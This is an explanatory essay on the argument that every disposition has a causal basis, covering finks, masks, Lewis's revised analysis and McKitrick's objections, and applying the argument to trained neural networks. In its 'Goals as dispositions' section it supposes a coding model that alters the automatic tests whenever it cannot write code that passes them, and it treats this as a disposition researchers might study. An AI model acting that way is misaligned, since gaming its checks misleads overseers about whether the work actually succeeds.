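# The Prior–Pargetter–Jackson argument that every disposition has a causal basis, and its application to trained neural networks

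## What are a disposition, a causal basis and a trained network?

In philosophy, a disposition is a property of tending to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances. Fragility is the standard example, since a fragile glass breaks if someone strikes it. Solubility, elasticity and electrical conductivity are also dispositions, as are character traits such as cowardice, the tendency to flee from danger. Prior, Pargetter and Jackson argued in *Three theses about dispositions* (1982) that every disposition has a causal basis, a property of the object that causes the behaviour in the right circumstances. The causal basis of the glass's fragility presumably has to do with how its atoms hold together. Philosophers have disputed the argument ever since. It also bears on trained neural networks, because people who study AI systems often describe them by what they tend to do and want to know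 whether those tendencies have a causal basis in the system.

### The fragile glass

The bearer of a disposition is the thing that has it, here the glass. The stimulus is the circumstances in which the disposition shows itself, such as a blow, and the manifestation is the behaviour that the bearer is disposed to produce, such as breaking. McKitrick (1999), in *The Metaphysics of Dispositions*, includes in the circumstances both the blow and the background conditions that the breaking needs, such as air temperature and gravity. The manifestation need not take place in the bearer. If a remark is provocative, for example, the manifestation occurs in whoever it provokes.

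A glass can be fragile even if it never breaks. More generally, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), nothing about an object's actual behaviour is ever necessary for it to have the dispositions it has. Two glasses with the same uneventful history can differ in fragility. This makes dispositions puzzling, because anyone can measure a glass's size and shape, but its fragility concerns an event that may never happen.

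Everyday words for dispositions tend to leave the stimulus and the manifestation vague. For example, it is unclear whether a house of cards is fragile, since it collapses rather than shatters, and whether twisting counts as a stimulus or only striking does. Philosophers avoid such questions by distinguishing conventional names for dispositions, like "fragile", from canonical names that specify both the stimulus and the manifestation, like "the disposition to break in response to being struck". In what follows, "fragility" means the disposition to break when struck.

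### "If it were struck, it would break"

Calling a glass fragile means roughly that it would break if it were struck. Prior and colleagues used a version that specifies times, in which the glass would break at *t* + δ if it were knocked at time *t*, where δ is a short interval. What could make such a sentence true of a glass that nobody touches?

The usual answer comes from the philosopher David Lewis and is described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*. It uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have gone, including our own world. Among the worlds in which someone knocks the glass at *t*, philosophers call those that most resemble ours the closest. The sentence is true if the glass breaks in all of the closest worlds and false if it survives in any of them. These worlds contain the same glass with the same structure, on the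 same shelf, under the same laws of nature, and they differ from ours only as much as is needed to get a hammer to the glass. Worlds in which the glass is made of steel, or in which the laws make glass bounce, are further away.

Sentences of this form are called counterfactuals, which is a little misleading because the "if" part need not be false, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) notes. When someone does knock the glass at *t*, our own world is the closest world where the glass is knocked.

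An object can have a disposition even when the corresponding conditional is false. A fragile glass wrapped in packing material would survive a blow, yet most people would still call it fragile. Lewis's remedy was to specify the stimulus more precisely, so that the wrapped glass has the disposition to break when struck without its packing. Philosophers have long disputed whether this remedy works in every case. The 1982 argument depends on the conditional because, as McKitrick reports, Prior, Pargetter and Jackson took it to define what "fragile" means.

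### The causal basis

An explanation of why a glass shattered can usually say more than that it was fragile. McKitrick describes how the blow warps the glass and strains the bonds in its silicon structure. Some of the bonds break, which starts a chain reaction of further breaks, and the glass falls apart. That type of bonding is the causal basis of the glass's fragility. Dispositions and causal bases do not correspond one to one. Quite different structures make a wine glass and an eggshell fragile, while in metals a single basis underlies both electrical and thermal conductivity.

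Prior and colleagues defined a causal basis more exactly, treating surefire and probabilistic dispositions separately. A surefire disposition always manifests when the stimulus occurs. Its causal basis is the property or set of properties of the bearer that, together with the stimulus, is the "causally operative sufficient condition" for the manifestation (quoted in Stamets 2020). A probabilistic disposition only gives the manifestation a certain chance. Its causal basis is the property or set of properties that, together with the stimulus, is "causally sufficient for the relevant chance of the manifestation".

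Let *B* be the causal basis, *S* the stimulus and *M* the manifestation. In the surefire case, the laws of nature guarantee that *M* follows whenever a thing has *B* and undergoes *S*. In the probabilistic case, the laws guarantee only that *M* then has some chance *p* of following. The 1982 paper mentions the example of radioactive decay. Suppose an atom has a one-half chance of decaying within the hour. Its causal basis doesn't guarantee that it will decay, and nothing else has to. The basis does guarantee that the chance is one half, whether or not the atom decays.

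A causal basis must be operative as well as sufficient. Suppose a bullet shatters a glass an instant before a hammer lands. The hammer blow would have been enough to break the glass, but the bullet broke it first, so the blow was sufficient without being operative. Stamets complains, with some justification, that "operative" is ambiguous. It could mean that the basis produces the manifestation, or only that the basis is relevant to explaining it, and the second claim is much easier to accept.

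The definition also does not require the basis to be a categorical property, meaning one that is not defined by what its bearer would do. Shape is an example, since we can call something square without saying how it would behave if someone hit it. Molecular bonding is harder to classify. The philosopher David Armstrong thought that talk of bonding was itself talk of the bonded things' dispositions. If he was right, the basis of the glass's fragility is another disposition, which the 1982 definition allows.

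The definition also doesn't require the basis to be intrinsic. A thing has its intrinsic properties, such as mass, regardless of its surroundings, while its extrinsic properties depend on them. McKitrick argues that some dispositions, such as vulnerability, are extrinsic. A vulnerable thing stops being vulnerable if someone builds a fortress around it, although nothing inside it has changed. Lewis's later account of dispositions did require an intrinsic basis. Prior and colleagues did not, and remarked of the causal basis that they had argued "only that it exists". This makes their claim easier to defend but less informative, because someone can know that a disposition has a causal basis without knowing what kind of property to look for.

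### The three theses

The 1982 paper defends these claims:

- The causal thesis: necessarily, every disposition has a causal basis.
- The distinctness thesis: a disposition is not identical to its causal basis.
- The impotence thesis: the basis causes the manifestation, and the disposition itself does not.

The causal thesis, the subject here, is a claim about every possible disposition, including irreducibly probabilistic ones. A chemist who discovers the basis of one more disposition therefore adds an example but does not prove the thesis. The distinctness thesis is needed because the causal thesis alone would allow a disposition to be its own basis. Prior, Pargetter and Jackson argue that the impotence thesis follows from the other two. If the basis already does all the causing that any property of the glass does, and fragility is not the basis, then there is nothing left for fragility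 to cause.

Prior and colleagues argued for the causal thesis by cases, taking deterministic worlds separately from chancy ones. Determinism, roughly as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* defines it, is the claim that the laws of nature and the state of the world at one time fix everything that happens later. McKitrick quotes two other formulations. Lewis's is that no two possible worlds that obey the laws can match exactly up to some moment and then diverge. In the 1982 paper, determinism amounts to the view that sufficiently similar repetitions must have the same result. For example, if two perfectly similar glasses are struck in perfectly similar ways, either both break or neither does. In a chancy world, the laws may fix only the probability of each outcome. None of these formulations of determinism uses the word "cause", although the argument later relies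 on determinism to supply a cause.

### Trained networks

A neural network is a mathematical function containing a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. In a language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, the input is text split into word pieces, or tokens. Training typically starts from random weights. An algorithm runs the network on a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next token with the actual next token, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. Further rounds of training then favour outputs that people or automatic checks score highly. After training, the weights ordinarily stay the same from one conversation to the next.

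When a user enters a prompt, the network converts each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers. A simple layer multiplies its input *x* by a table of weights *W*, adds a further list of weights *b*, and applies a fixed function *f*, giving *f*(*Wx* + *b*). The intermediate numbers are called activations and, unlike the weights, depend on the input. At the end, the network assigns a score to every token in its vocabulary. The program turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. If there were only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The program then picks a token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. It adds the token to the text and runs the network again for the next one.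 Operators can also turn sampling off, so that the program always picks the highest-scoring token.

### Goals as dispositions

Suppose a model that writes software receives a task along with some automatic tests. Nearly every time, it produces code that passes the tests, and when it cannot find such code, it alters the tests. An observer might say that the model has the goal of passing tests. On one reading, the observer means only that the model has a certain disposition. The network is the bearer of the disposition, the task with its tests is the stimulus, and output that gets the tests to pass is the manifestation.

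This reading follows a respectable tradition that was developed for people, not machines. Mumford (1998), in *Dispositions*, reports the view that believing something is a matter of being disposed to act in fitting ways when the occasion arises. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle went further and treated statements about dispositions as only hypothetical predictions. Petersson (1999) explains that, on this view, when we say people want something, we are only predicting what they would do if certain things happened, and are making no claim about their inner states.

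Petersson thinks that Ryle gave up too much, and cites the 1982 paper in support. On Petersson's view, anyone who calls a thing brittle already claims to know something about its inner nature. Owens (2014) takes a position between Ryle's and Petersson's, on which everyday talk of mental states describes a person's overall profile of dispositions rather than internal states with particular causal roles, but can still explain behaviour causally.

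The same choice arises for the model and its tests. Suppose the model's goal is a disposition. If Ryle was right about dispositions, attributing the goal to the model is just predicting its outputs, and gives no reason to expect a corresponding property in the network. If the causal thesis is true, some property of the network must, together with the task, cause the test-passing output or determine its probability. Researchers could then try to find that property, watch for it in other models, or change it. They would also have a reason to take the goal seriously on tasks nobody has tried, much as people handle an unbroken glass with care.

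The 1982 definition allows a causal basis to be a set of properties, and doesn't require those properties to be related in any particular way. So the basis of the model's test-passing could be a compact mechanism that somehow represents passing tests as the goal, or it could be many unrelated properties, spread over millions of weights, that happen to push the output the same way.

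## How does the argument run if the world is deterministic?

The causal thesis conflicts with Ryle's view that statements about dispositions are only predictions. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Ryle held that to call glass brittle is to say that it would shatter if struck or strained. On this view, to have a disposition "is not to be in a particular state" but only to be bound or liable to enter one when some condition is met.

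### Ryle's inference tickets

Ryle compared dispositional statements to railway tickets. A law of nature is like a season ticket because it entitles anyone who knows it to infer one fact from another whenever the occasion arises. Someone who knows how length affects a pendulum's swing can measure two pendulums and infer how much slower the longer one will be. "This lump of sugar is soluble" works in much the same way but covers only one lump. Whenever and wherever the lump goes into water, the statement entitles people to infer that it will dissolve. Likewise, if John Doe has read a French telegram, "John Doe knows French" entitles them to infer that he understood it. In Ryle's view, such statements license inferences and do not report any state of affairs, hidden or otherwise.

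Ryle had two replies to people who feel that a wire cannot be conductive unless some hidden process is going on in it. First, we often know that a wire conducts electricity without having discovered any such process, and discovering one would only entitle us to make predictions that we already make. Second, we could infer the hidden process only from the success of those predictions. If ordinary inferences need hidden "rails" to run on, this inference needs them too, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* explicitly applies this reasoning to philosophers who think that dispositions require causal bases.

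Neither reply seriously weakens the causal thesis. The first is about what people need to know to make predictions, but a glass could need a causal basis even if nobody needed to know about it. Ryle also underrated the discovery. Someone who knows which bonds give way in a glass can work out what would toughen it, which they could not do from the conditional "it would break if struck" alone. The regress is a problem for anyone who holds that every inference needs a hidden fact behind it, but Prior and colleagues did not argue from that principle. They started from the same conditional that Ryle used to explain "brittle", and tried to derive a causal basis from it and determinism.

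### The steps

McKitrick sets the argument out in nine steps. Spelled out a little further, and with an unstated assumption added as step 10, it goes like this:

1. Our world is deterministic, and it contains a glass that is fragile at time *t*. (Supposition)
2. A glass is fragile at *t* if and only if it would break at *t* + δ if someone knocked it at *t*. (Premise)
3. That conditional is true if and only if the glass breaks at *t* + δ in all the closest worlds where someone knocks it at *t*. (Premise)
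4. Those closest worlds are deterministic and have the same laws as ours. (Premise)
5. So in each of them, the laws and the earlier state of the world either guarantee that the glass breaks or guarantee that it doesn't. (From 4)
6. If in any of them they guarantee that it doesn't break, the glass is not fragile. (From 2 and 3)
7. So in each of them they guarantee that it breaks. (From 1, 5 and 6)
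8. Any event that the laws and the earlier state of the world guarantee has a causally sufficient condition that operated to produce it. (Premise)
9. So in each of these worlds, the breaking has such a condition. (From 7 and 8)
10. Besides the knock, that condition includes some property of the glass, and the glass in our world has this property too. (Premise)
11. So the glass in our world has a causal basis for its fragility. (From 9 and 10)

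The argument uses other possible worlds because the glass might never be knocked in ours. In that case, there would be no breaking in our world, and so nothing that causes it.

Step 2, the link between being fragile and breaking if knocked, had wide support in 1982. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine among those who had endorsed it. Step 3 is the possible-worlds account of counterfactuals.

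Step 4 is the claim that the closest worlds share our laws. Prior and colleagues defend it briefly, in a passage McKitrick quotes, on the ground that to suppose otherwise would be "a gratuitous departure from actuality". The claim is slightly too strong. Suppose that nobody in fact knocks the glass at *t*. Under determinism, two worlds with the same laws cannot match until just before *t* and then diverge, so a world with exactly our laws in which someone does knock the glass must have differed from ours all the way back. David Lewis preferred to keep the past as it was and allow the closest worlds a small breach of our laws shortly before the knock. The argument still works on his view, because it requires our laws to hold only from the knock onwards, to settle what the glass does next.

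The other two premises are less well supported. Prior and colleagues assert that step 8 "follows from Determinism", although determinism as they state it does not mention causes. They do not argue for step 10. Stamets (2020), in *Qualities as Truthmakers*, points out that their definition of a causal basis already requires the basis to belong to the object.

Step 1 may well be false of our world, but the steps don't depend on the world being ours or on the object being a glass. If they are sound, they apply to any disposition in any deterministic world, so a counterexample to the causal thesis could come only from an indeterministic world. Prior and colleagues deal with those worlds separately.

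### Finks and masks

Critics have attacked step 2 more heavily than any other premise. In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis (1997) admits that "all of us used to think" something like it, and credits C. B. Martin with refuting it. Martin's counterexample had circulated for years before he published it in 1994.

Objects can gain and lose dispositions. Almost anything could cause an object to lose a disposition, including the stimulus for that disposition. A wire is live if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. Martin imagined attaching a device he called an electro-fink to a live wire. The device does nothing until a conductor touches the wire, and then it instantly makes the wire dead. Before the touch, the wire is live, but it would not conduct if a conductor touched it. The device can also work in the opposite direction, making a dead wire live as soon as a conductor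 touches it, so that the wire is dead before the touch but would conduct if touched. Philosophers now use "fink" for anything that removes or adds a disposition in response to that disposition's stimulus.

One might object that no device acts instantly. If the wire stays live for even a moment after the touch, some current flows and the conditional is true. Lewis answers by choosing a manifestation that takes time, namely a current strong enough, for long enough, to electrocute someone. A circuit breaker is fast enough to interrupt that partway through.

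Lewis also describes a sorcerer who likes a certain glass and watches over it, ready to cast a spell that will toughen it the moment anyone strikes it. The sorcerer has not yet done anything to the glass, and it is intrinsically just like the others from its production line. Those are fragile, so Lewis concludes that this one is too, even though it would not break if someone struck it.

Masks, by contrast, block a disposition's manifestation without changing the disposition. The packing around the wrapped glass is a mask. In another example, from Stamets, someone swallows arsenic and soon afterwards takes enough dimercaprol, a medicine that interrupts the process by which arsenic kills. The person survives, although the arsenic keeps its power to kill.

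The sorcerer's glass is a counterexample to step 6, which says that a glass is not fragile if it is guaranteed to survive in one of the closest worlds. In the closest worlds where someone knocks this glass, the sorcerer is still watching and the spell still works, so the glass survives even though it is fragile. The later steps concern the cause of the glass's breaking, so they don't apply if it doesn't break. A wrapped glass is also a counterexample, because it is still in its packing in the closest worlds where someone knocks it.

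Both glasses have an ordinary causal basis in the way their atoms are bonded, so they are not counterexamples to the causal thesis. But the argument gives no reason to believe the thesis, which is about all dispositions and so needs an argument that covers them all.

Finks that add a disposition are a problem for step 10. Suppose the sorcerer will make a tough glass fragile the moment anyone strikes it. In the closest worlds where someone strikes the glass, it breaks, and some property of the glass helps to cause the breaking. The glass in our world lacks that property. This case doesn't contradict the argument directly, since the argument is about glasses that are already fragile, but it shows that it isn't generally safe to infer that an unstruck glass already has whatever property would make it break.

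Lewis describes a fragile glass for which the same inference fails. The glass has one basis for its fragility, *B*₁. If someone struck it, it would immediately lose *B*₁, gain a different basis, *B*₂, and break because of *B*₂. Steps 1 to 9 could all be true of this glass, but they lead to *B*₂, which the glass in our world lacks, rather than to *B*₁, the causal basis it does have.

Lewis thought the 1982 argument's reliance on the simple conditional was a flaw but "not a serious one". Most fragile things that are struck break, and most of the others would break if struck, so in most cases there is or would be a breaking that needs a cause. This is a good reason to think that fragile things usually have causal bases, but that conclusion is much weaker than the claim that every disposition must have one.

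A stronger defence would use Lewis's point about the production line. An exact duplicate of the sorcerer's glass, placed somewhere with no sorcerer and no packing, is fragile and would break if struck, so the argument applies to it. If the argument shows that the duplicate has an intrinsic basis, the sorcerer's glass must have that basis too. This defence assumes that duplicates have the same dispositions and that the basis is intrinsic, and Prior and colleagues argued for neither. It also fails when the protection is built into the glass. If the glass contains a mechanism that hardens it on impact, every exact duplicate contains that mechanism and survives too.

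### Lewis's new definition

Lewis's own response to finks was to replace the simple conditional with a more complicated definition. A thing *x* has at time *t* the disposition to produce manifestation *M* under stimulus *S* if and only if:

- *x* has some intrinsic property *B* at *t*, and
- for some time *t*′ later than *t*, if *x* underwent *S* at *t* and kept *B* until *t*′, then *S* and *x*'s having *B* would together be an *x*-complete cause of *M*.

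An *x*-complete cause leaves out none of the intrinsic properties of *x* that contribute to the effect, though it may leave out events elsewhere.

The requirement that *x* keep *B* lets the sorcerer's glass count as fragile. If someone struck the glass, it would lose *B* and survive, but if someone struck it and it kept *B*, it would break. Both conditionals can be true, because the second is about more remote worlds in which the spell fails. Lewis considered holding the glass's whole intrinsic character fixed instead of just *B*, but saw that this would hold too much fixed. A glass whose intrinsic character stayed the same throughout a blow would not bend or vibrate, so it would not break.

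*B* also has to be a cause of the breaking, which excludes irrelevant properties such as the colour of the glass. The requirement that *B* be *x*-complete excludes cases where the glass has only part of what it takes to break. Suppose a glass has *B* but would gain a further property *B*′ only at the moment of impact, and the two together would make it break. *B* would then be one of the causes of the breaking, but it seems wrong to call the glass fragile before anyone has struck it.

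Lewis uses an example to illustrate why *B* must be intrinsic. Willie is a weakling and a pacifist, but he has a very big brother who is neither. Anyone who bothers Willie will be harmed, partly because Willie has such a brother. If extrinsic properties could serve as bases, the disposition to harm those people would be Willie's, but Lewis thinks it clearly belongs to the brother.

On this definition, having a suitable *B* is part of having a disposition, so everything that has a disposition has a causal basis. The causal thesis is then true by definition, like the claim that every orphan has lost a parent.

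Lewis's definition gives Prior and her colleagues no independent support. If we put it in place of step 2, it follows immediately that a fragile glass has a basis, without any appeal to determinism, the laws or the closest worlds. Anyone who doubted the conclusion now has the same reason to doubt the definition. Lewis wrote that Prior and her co-authors had argued "convincingly" for the thesis that every disposition has a causal basis, and he proposed to assume it, or at least to set aside any dispositions that have no basis. Citing his definition as evidence for the thesis would therefore be circular.

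The new definition also has trouble with masks. A wrapped glass keeps its bonding when struck but doesn't break, so by the definition it is not disposed to break when struck. Lewis's remedy of specifying the stimulus more precisely creates a problem here because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, an unwrapped duplicate is undoubtedly disposed to break when struck. Two intrinsically identical glasses would then differ in a disposition, which contradicts the principle Lewis relied on in his treatment of the sorcerer's glass.

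The philosopher Sungho Choi argues that if Lewis may describe the stimulus more specifically to deal with masks, defenders of the simple conditional may do the same for both masks and finks. On this approach, the sorcerer's glass is not disposed to break when struck, but it is disposed to break when struck with no sorcerer interfering, and in those circumstances it would break. The definition of a disposition then doesn't need to mention a basis. The drawback is that some dispositions depend on an object's surroundings, since the sorcerer's glass lacks a disposition that its unguarded duplicates have.

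*On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions* raises the further difficulty that nobody can list everything that might interfere with a glass's breaking, and that a catch-all phrase such as "with nothing preventing it from being fragile" uses the word it is meant to define. This is a serious fault in a definition of "fragile", but it matters less to the 1982 argument. That argument needs only the claim that a fragile thing would break in suitable circumstances, whether or not anyone can describe those circumstances without using the word "fragile". Defenders of the argument are therefore better off with Choi's approach than with Lewis's, because it gives them a version of step 2 that finks and masks do not refute and that does not already contain the conclusion. They still need to answer the case of the glass that would swap one basis for another.

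### Could something be disposed without a basis?

McKitrick argues that the concept of a disposition does not include having a causal basis. Suppose an object produces *M* whenever it is in circumstances *C*. Investigators have a nearly complete list of the object's properties and of what each one causes, and nothing on the list causes *M*. They must decide whether to add "disposed to produce *M* in *C*". McKitrick thinks it natural to add it, even if the disposition is inexplicable, and thinks that refusing would depart further from the way people use the word than adding it would.

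This seems right about the word. Lewis's definition, if applied to McKitrick's object, would imply that the object is not disposed to produce *M* in *C*, even though it has never failed to do so. Lewis avoids that result only because he set such cases aside at the start.

A defender of the definition could reply that the list is only nearly complete and that the basis must be among the missing properties. McKitrick questions what justifies that assumption. The meaning of "disposition" doesn't, because someone could understand the word and still wonder whether there was anything left to find. The defender could also reserve the word for things that have bases, but McKitrick thinks this would settle at most how the word is used. It would still be an open question whether an object could reliably produce *M* in *C* without a separate property that causes *M*.

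The objection is less effective against the causal thesis itself. It shows that we can imagine discovering an object with a disposition and no basis. We can also imagine discovering that water is not H₂O, yet many philosophers hold that water could not have been anything else. The causal thesis might likewise be necessarily true without being true by definition, and the argument from determinism is an attempt to show this necessity. If McKitrick's object exists in a deterministic world, by step 8 something causes *M* each time it happens. McKitrick could answer that the cause lies outside the object, that the disposition itself is the cause, or that laws can guarantee an uncaused event. The meaning of "disposition" does not rule out any of these answers.

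## Does determinism guarantee a cause, and must the cause lie in the object?

Two of these answers also threaten the argument about an ordinary glass. If laws can guarantee an uncaused event, step 8 is false, because a glass could be certain to break when struck even though nothing caused it to break. If the cause can lie outside the object, step 10 is in doubt, because it assumes some property of the glass contributes to the breaking. Step 10 also assumes the unstruck glass in our world already has that property. McKitrick challenges all these assumptions.

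### Determinism and universal causation

The 1982 paper defines determinism so that similar glasses must respond to the same blow in the same way. Two glasses would meet this condition if both broke, even if nothing caused either break. Lewis's definition rules out two worlds that obey the same laws and match up to some time but then diverge, and it does not refer to causes either. Lewis added in *Causation* (1973) that he did not mean "any thesis of universal causation".

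Determinism, on either definition, does not imply universal causation, the principle that every event has a cause. Suppose it is a law that a light flashes every day at noon, whatever else has happened. The flash occurs in every world that obeys this law, so it is compatible with determinism. But no earlier event seems to cause it, since it would have occurred whatever came before. Universal causation doesn't imply determinism either, if a cause can merely give its effect a certain chance of occurring.

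McKitrick concludes that step 8 of Prior and colleagues' argument relies on something like universal causation. Strictly, they need causes only for the manifestations of dispositions. But almost any kind of event is the manifestation of some disposition, so this weaker principle is not much easier to defend.

A defender could try to derive causes from determinism by choosing a suitable theory of causation. On regularity theories, which descend from David Hume, a cause is roughly any member of a minimal set of actual conditions that, given the laws, are jointly sufficient for the effect. A minimal set contains nothing superfluous. Suppose the laws and the earlier state of the world guarantee that a struck glass breaks. If we remove everything the guarantee doesn't need from that earlier state, we are left with such things as the blow, the bonding of the glass and the absence of packing. On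 a regularity theory, these are the causes of the break. The noon flash would still have no cause, because nothing would be left, but a fragile glass's breaking depends on a blow.

Regularity theories count too many things as causes. Lewis pointed out that a member of a minimal sufficient set might be an effect of the event, or a side effect of the event's real cause. For example, low air pressure causes both a falling barometer and a storm. Given the laws and a working barometer, the reading may be enough to guarantee the storm, but it doesn't cause the storm. The set might also contain something that would have caused the event if another cause had not acted first, like a hammer that lands just after a bullet has shattered the glass. This last case is a particular problem for the 1982 argument, because its definition of a basis requires a condition that is operative as well as sufficient,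 and a theory that can't distinguish the hammer from the bullet can't identify which condition is operative.

Lewis thought it was time to give up on regularity theories. His alternative starts from the idea that one event is a cause of another if the second would not have happened without the first. A cause can also act through a chain of such dependences. If a glass breaks when someone knocks it, and would not have broken otherwise, the knock is a cause of the break. This gives the defender a cause for each such break, but that cause is the knock, and the defender needs a property of the glass.

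### A world with laws and no causes

McKitrick suggests that in some possible world, the laws might ensure that one event is followed by a particular sequence of others, although "there is no causation going on". Such a world might contain only moving images, like those in a cinema but with no projector, film or screen. Whenever the image of a hammer meets the image of a glass, images of flying pieces follow, and exact laws govern where each piece goes. In a real cinema, one image doesn't cause the next, because the projector produces them all. Without the projector, it seems that nothing causes anything.

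Prior and colleagues cannot reply that nothing in this world is really fragile, because by step 2 a thing is fragile if it would break when knocked, and the image of the glass would break if knocked. McKitrick observes that any dispositions in a world without causation would lack a causal basis distinct from themselves.

Whether such a world is possible depends on what laws of nature are. Philosophers in the tradition of Hume hold that laws are a type of regularity in what happens, and many of them are also reductionists about causation. *Metaphysically Reductive Causation* makes the reductionist assumption that what happens, together with the fundamental laws, fixes what causes what. If this is right, two worlds cannot differ only in what causes what. For example, if hammers cause breaks in one world of moving images, they also do so in any world with the same images and the same laws. Nor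 can a world have exactly our history and our laws but no causation.

This is a good reply for worlds like ours, but it does not establish step 8 for every deterministic world. A world's history and laws might determine that some of its events have no causes. The noon flash is a plausible example, and a reductionist can easily accept it.

Other philosophers, including Armstrong, hold that a law is a relation of necessitation between properties, so that having one property makes it necessary that another follows. If this necessitation is a form of causing, the image of the hammer does cause the break. But some laws connect things without seeming to make one a cause of the other, such as the law relating the pressure of a gas to its temperature and volume at the same moment. Anyone who thinks laws can necessitate without causing has no obvious reason to reject the world of images.

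Dispositionalists offer the defender more help. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that a property consists in what it disposes its bearer to do, and that laws only describe these dispositions. On this view, if the images obey laws, they do so because of their own powers, and exercising a power is presumably a way of causing something. That would support step 8, but the cause might then be the disposition itself, which is not what Prior and colleagues wanted to show.

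Bertrand Russell argued that philosophers should dispense with causation. Eagle (2007) replies in *Pragmatic Causation* that Russell's explicit arguments fail if we tie causation less closely to determinism. That may be a good way to save causation, but it doesn't help a defender of step 8, who needs determinism to guarantee a cause.

Uncaused events might occur in both deterministic and indeterministic worlds, which is a problem for the claim that *every possible* disposition has a causal basis. It gives us no reason to doubt that the breaking of an actual glass has a cause. McKitrick notes that what Prior and colleagues say about indeterministic worlds seems to concern events with probabilistic causes rather than uncaused ones. She allows that an argument for all worlds in which every event has a cause might be good enough. Her more serious objection is that the 1982 argument fails even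 for those worlds.

### A cause outside the glass

Even if every breaking has a causally sufficient condition, McKitrick points out that this condition could lie entirely outside the glass. In a world where a spirit destroys anything that anyone strikes, a glass would break if someone struck it, and so would an anvil or a diamond. The blow and the spirit are sufficient for the breaking, whatever the object is like.

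As McKitrick notes, the 1982 paper defines a causal basis as a property of the object. This definition specifies what would count as a basis but doesn't guarantee that the glass has one.

Prior and colleagues did not require the basis to be intrinsic, so they could reply that the glass's causal basis is its extrinsic property of being within the spirit's reach. But any condition anywhere in the universe corresponds to some extrinsic property of the glass, such as being in a universe where that condition holds. If properties like these count, the glass trivially has a basis, and we learn nothing about the glass from knowing that it has one.

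A better reply compares the glass with something that is not fragile. If a steel mug were struck in the same way and in the same surroundings, it would survive, whereas the glass would break. Cases that are exactly alike must have the same result, so these two must differ in some way. The blow and the surroundings are the same, so the difference must lie in the objects.

Let *I* be an object's intrinsic state, *E* its surroundings and *S* the blow. In a deterministic world, the outcome is a function of these, *f*(*I*, *E*, *S*). If the glass breaks and the mug survives when *E* and *S* are the same for both, then *I* must differ between them. This argument is attractive because it relies on determinism as the 1982 paper states it and has no premise about causes.

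It does assume that some object would survive the blow in those surroundings. In the spirit's world nothing would, so there is nothing to compare the glass with. It also assumes that two objects can have exactly the same surroundings. A sorcerer might protect one glass and ignore its intrinsic duplicate on the same shelf. If both were struck, only the unprotected glass would break, because the two stand in different relations to the sorcerer. "The same surroundings" therefore has to include relations of this sort. Finally, it assumes that the glass breaks partly because of the feature that distinguishes it from the mug, since a difference between the two need not be a cause of the breaking.

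Where these assumptions hold, the property can belong to the object even if something else contributes more to the effect. In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis describes a man who hates styrofoam. When someone strikes a styrofoam dish, the man hears the distinctive sound it makes and tears it apart. A wooden bowl would make a different sound and survive. Comparing the two correctly identifies the dish's material as a partial cause of the breaking, since the material produces the sound.

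Lewis wasn't sure whether to call such a dish fragile, since fragile things normally break more directly. But he had no doubt that HIV is lethal, as everyone calls it, even though it kills by weakening the body's defences against other infections. So a basis in the bearer can depend heavily on things outside it to produce the effect. The dish's property is sufficient for the breaking only together with the blow and the surroundings, so the surroundings must count as part of the stimulus, as McKitrick's background conditions do.

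### From the struck glass to the unstruck one

Even if some property of the glass helps to cause the breaking, so far we know only that the glass has this property in worlds where someone strikes it, and nobody has struck it in our world. A glass that is being struck is bending, has cracks spreading through it, and is in contact with a hammer. Properties like these help to break it, but an idle glass lacks them, so they can't be the basis of its fragility.

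McKitrick's objection is especially strong if the property is extrinsic. For example, the struck glass is in the path of a hammer, but there may be no hammer near ours. Therefore, letting extrinsic properties count is an easy way to avoid the previous difficulty, but it makes this one worse.

One remedy is to look at the moment just before the hammer makes contact. Under determinism, the state of the world at that moment, together with the laws, already guarantees the break, though the glass is not yet bending or cracking. If the glass about to be struck is intrinsically just like our glass, then our glass also has any intrinsic property that that glass contributes to the breaking.

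Whether the glass in the closest worlds is just like ours depends on which worlds count as closest. If they have exactly our laws, as Prior, Pargetter and Jackson said, their pasts differ from ours all the way back, and nothing in the 1982 argument ensures that the glass was the same. If Lewis is right to allow a small breach of our laws, the closest worlds match ours exactly, glass included, until shortly before the knock. The 1982 argument therefore works better with Lewis's closest worlds than with the ones Prior, Pargetter and Jackson chose.

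Even a perfect match may lead to the wrong property. In the earlier example, a sorcerer would make a tough glass fragile as soon as anyone struck it. Just before the blow, the glass has a property that will contribute to its destruction, namely whatever makes it susceptible to the spell. The unstruck glass has this property too, but being susceptible to spells does not make a tough glass fragile.

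Part of the problem is that susceptibility to the spell does only one of the two jobs that philosophers traditionally expect a causal basis to do. It helps to cause the manifestation, but the object's having the disposition does not depend on it. In *Unfinkable dispositions*, Handfield distinguishes these jobs and thinks that something could do one without the other. Ferreira Ruiz and Hundertmark (2024), in *What are the Causal Bases of Dispositions?*, require both. On their account, a causal basis is a possible cause of the manifestation and also the ground of the disposition, meaning what the object has the disposition in virtue of.

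To exclude such cases, the argument needs to assume that the blow would not itself supply what the glass needs to break. Schlosser states a suitable condition in *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, though he uses it to improve Lewis's definition of a disposition. The basis and the stimulus must be "otherwise independent". They may interact to produce the manifestation, and this interaction may change or destroy the basis, as when a breaking glass loses the bonds that made it fragile. But the stimulus must not add or remove the basis in any other way. This excludes both the sorcerer and the glass that would swap one basis for another on impact.

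Schlosser argues that we assume this independence when we describe ordinary things as fragile. That seems right, and it makes the assumption reasonable for an ordinary glass. But the assumption isn't true of every possible glass, so an argument that relies on it is less general than Prior and colleagues claimed.

### The argument with its missing premises

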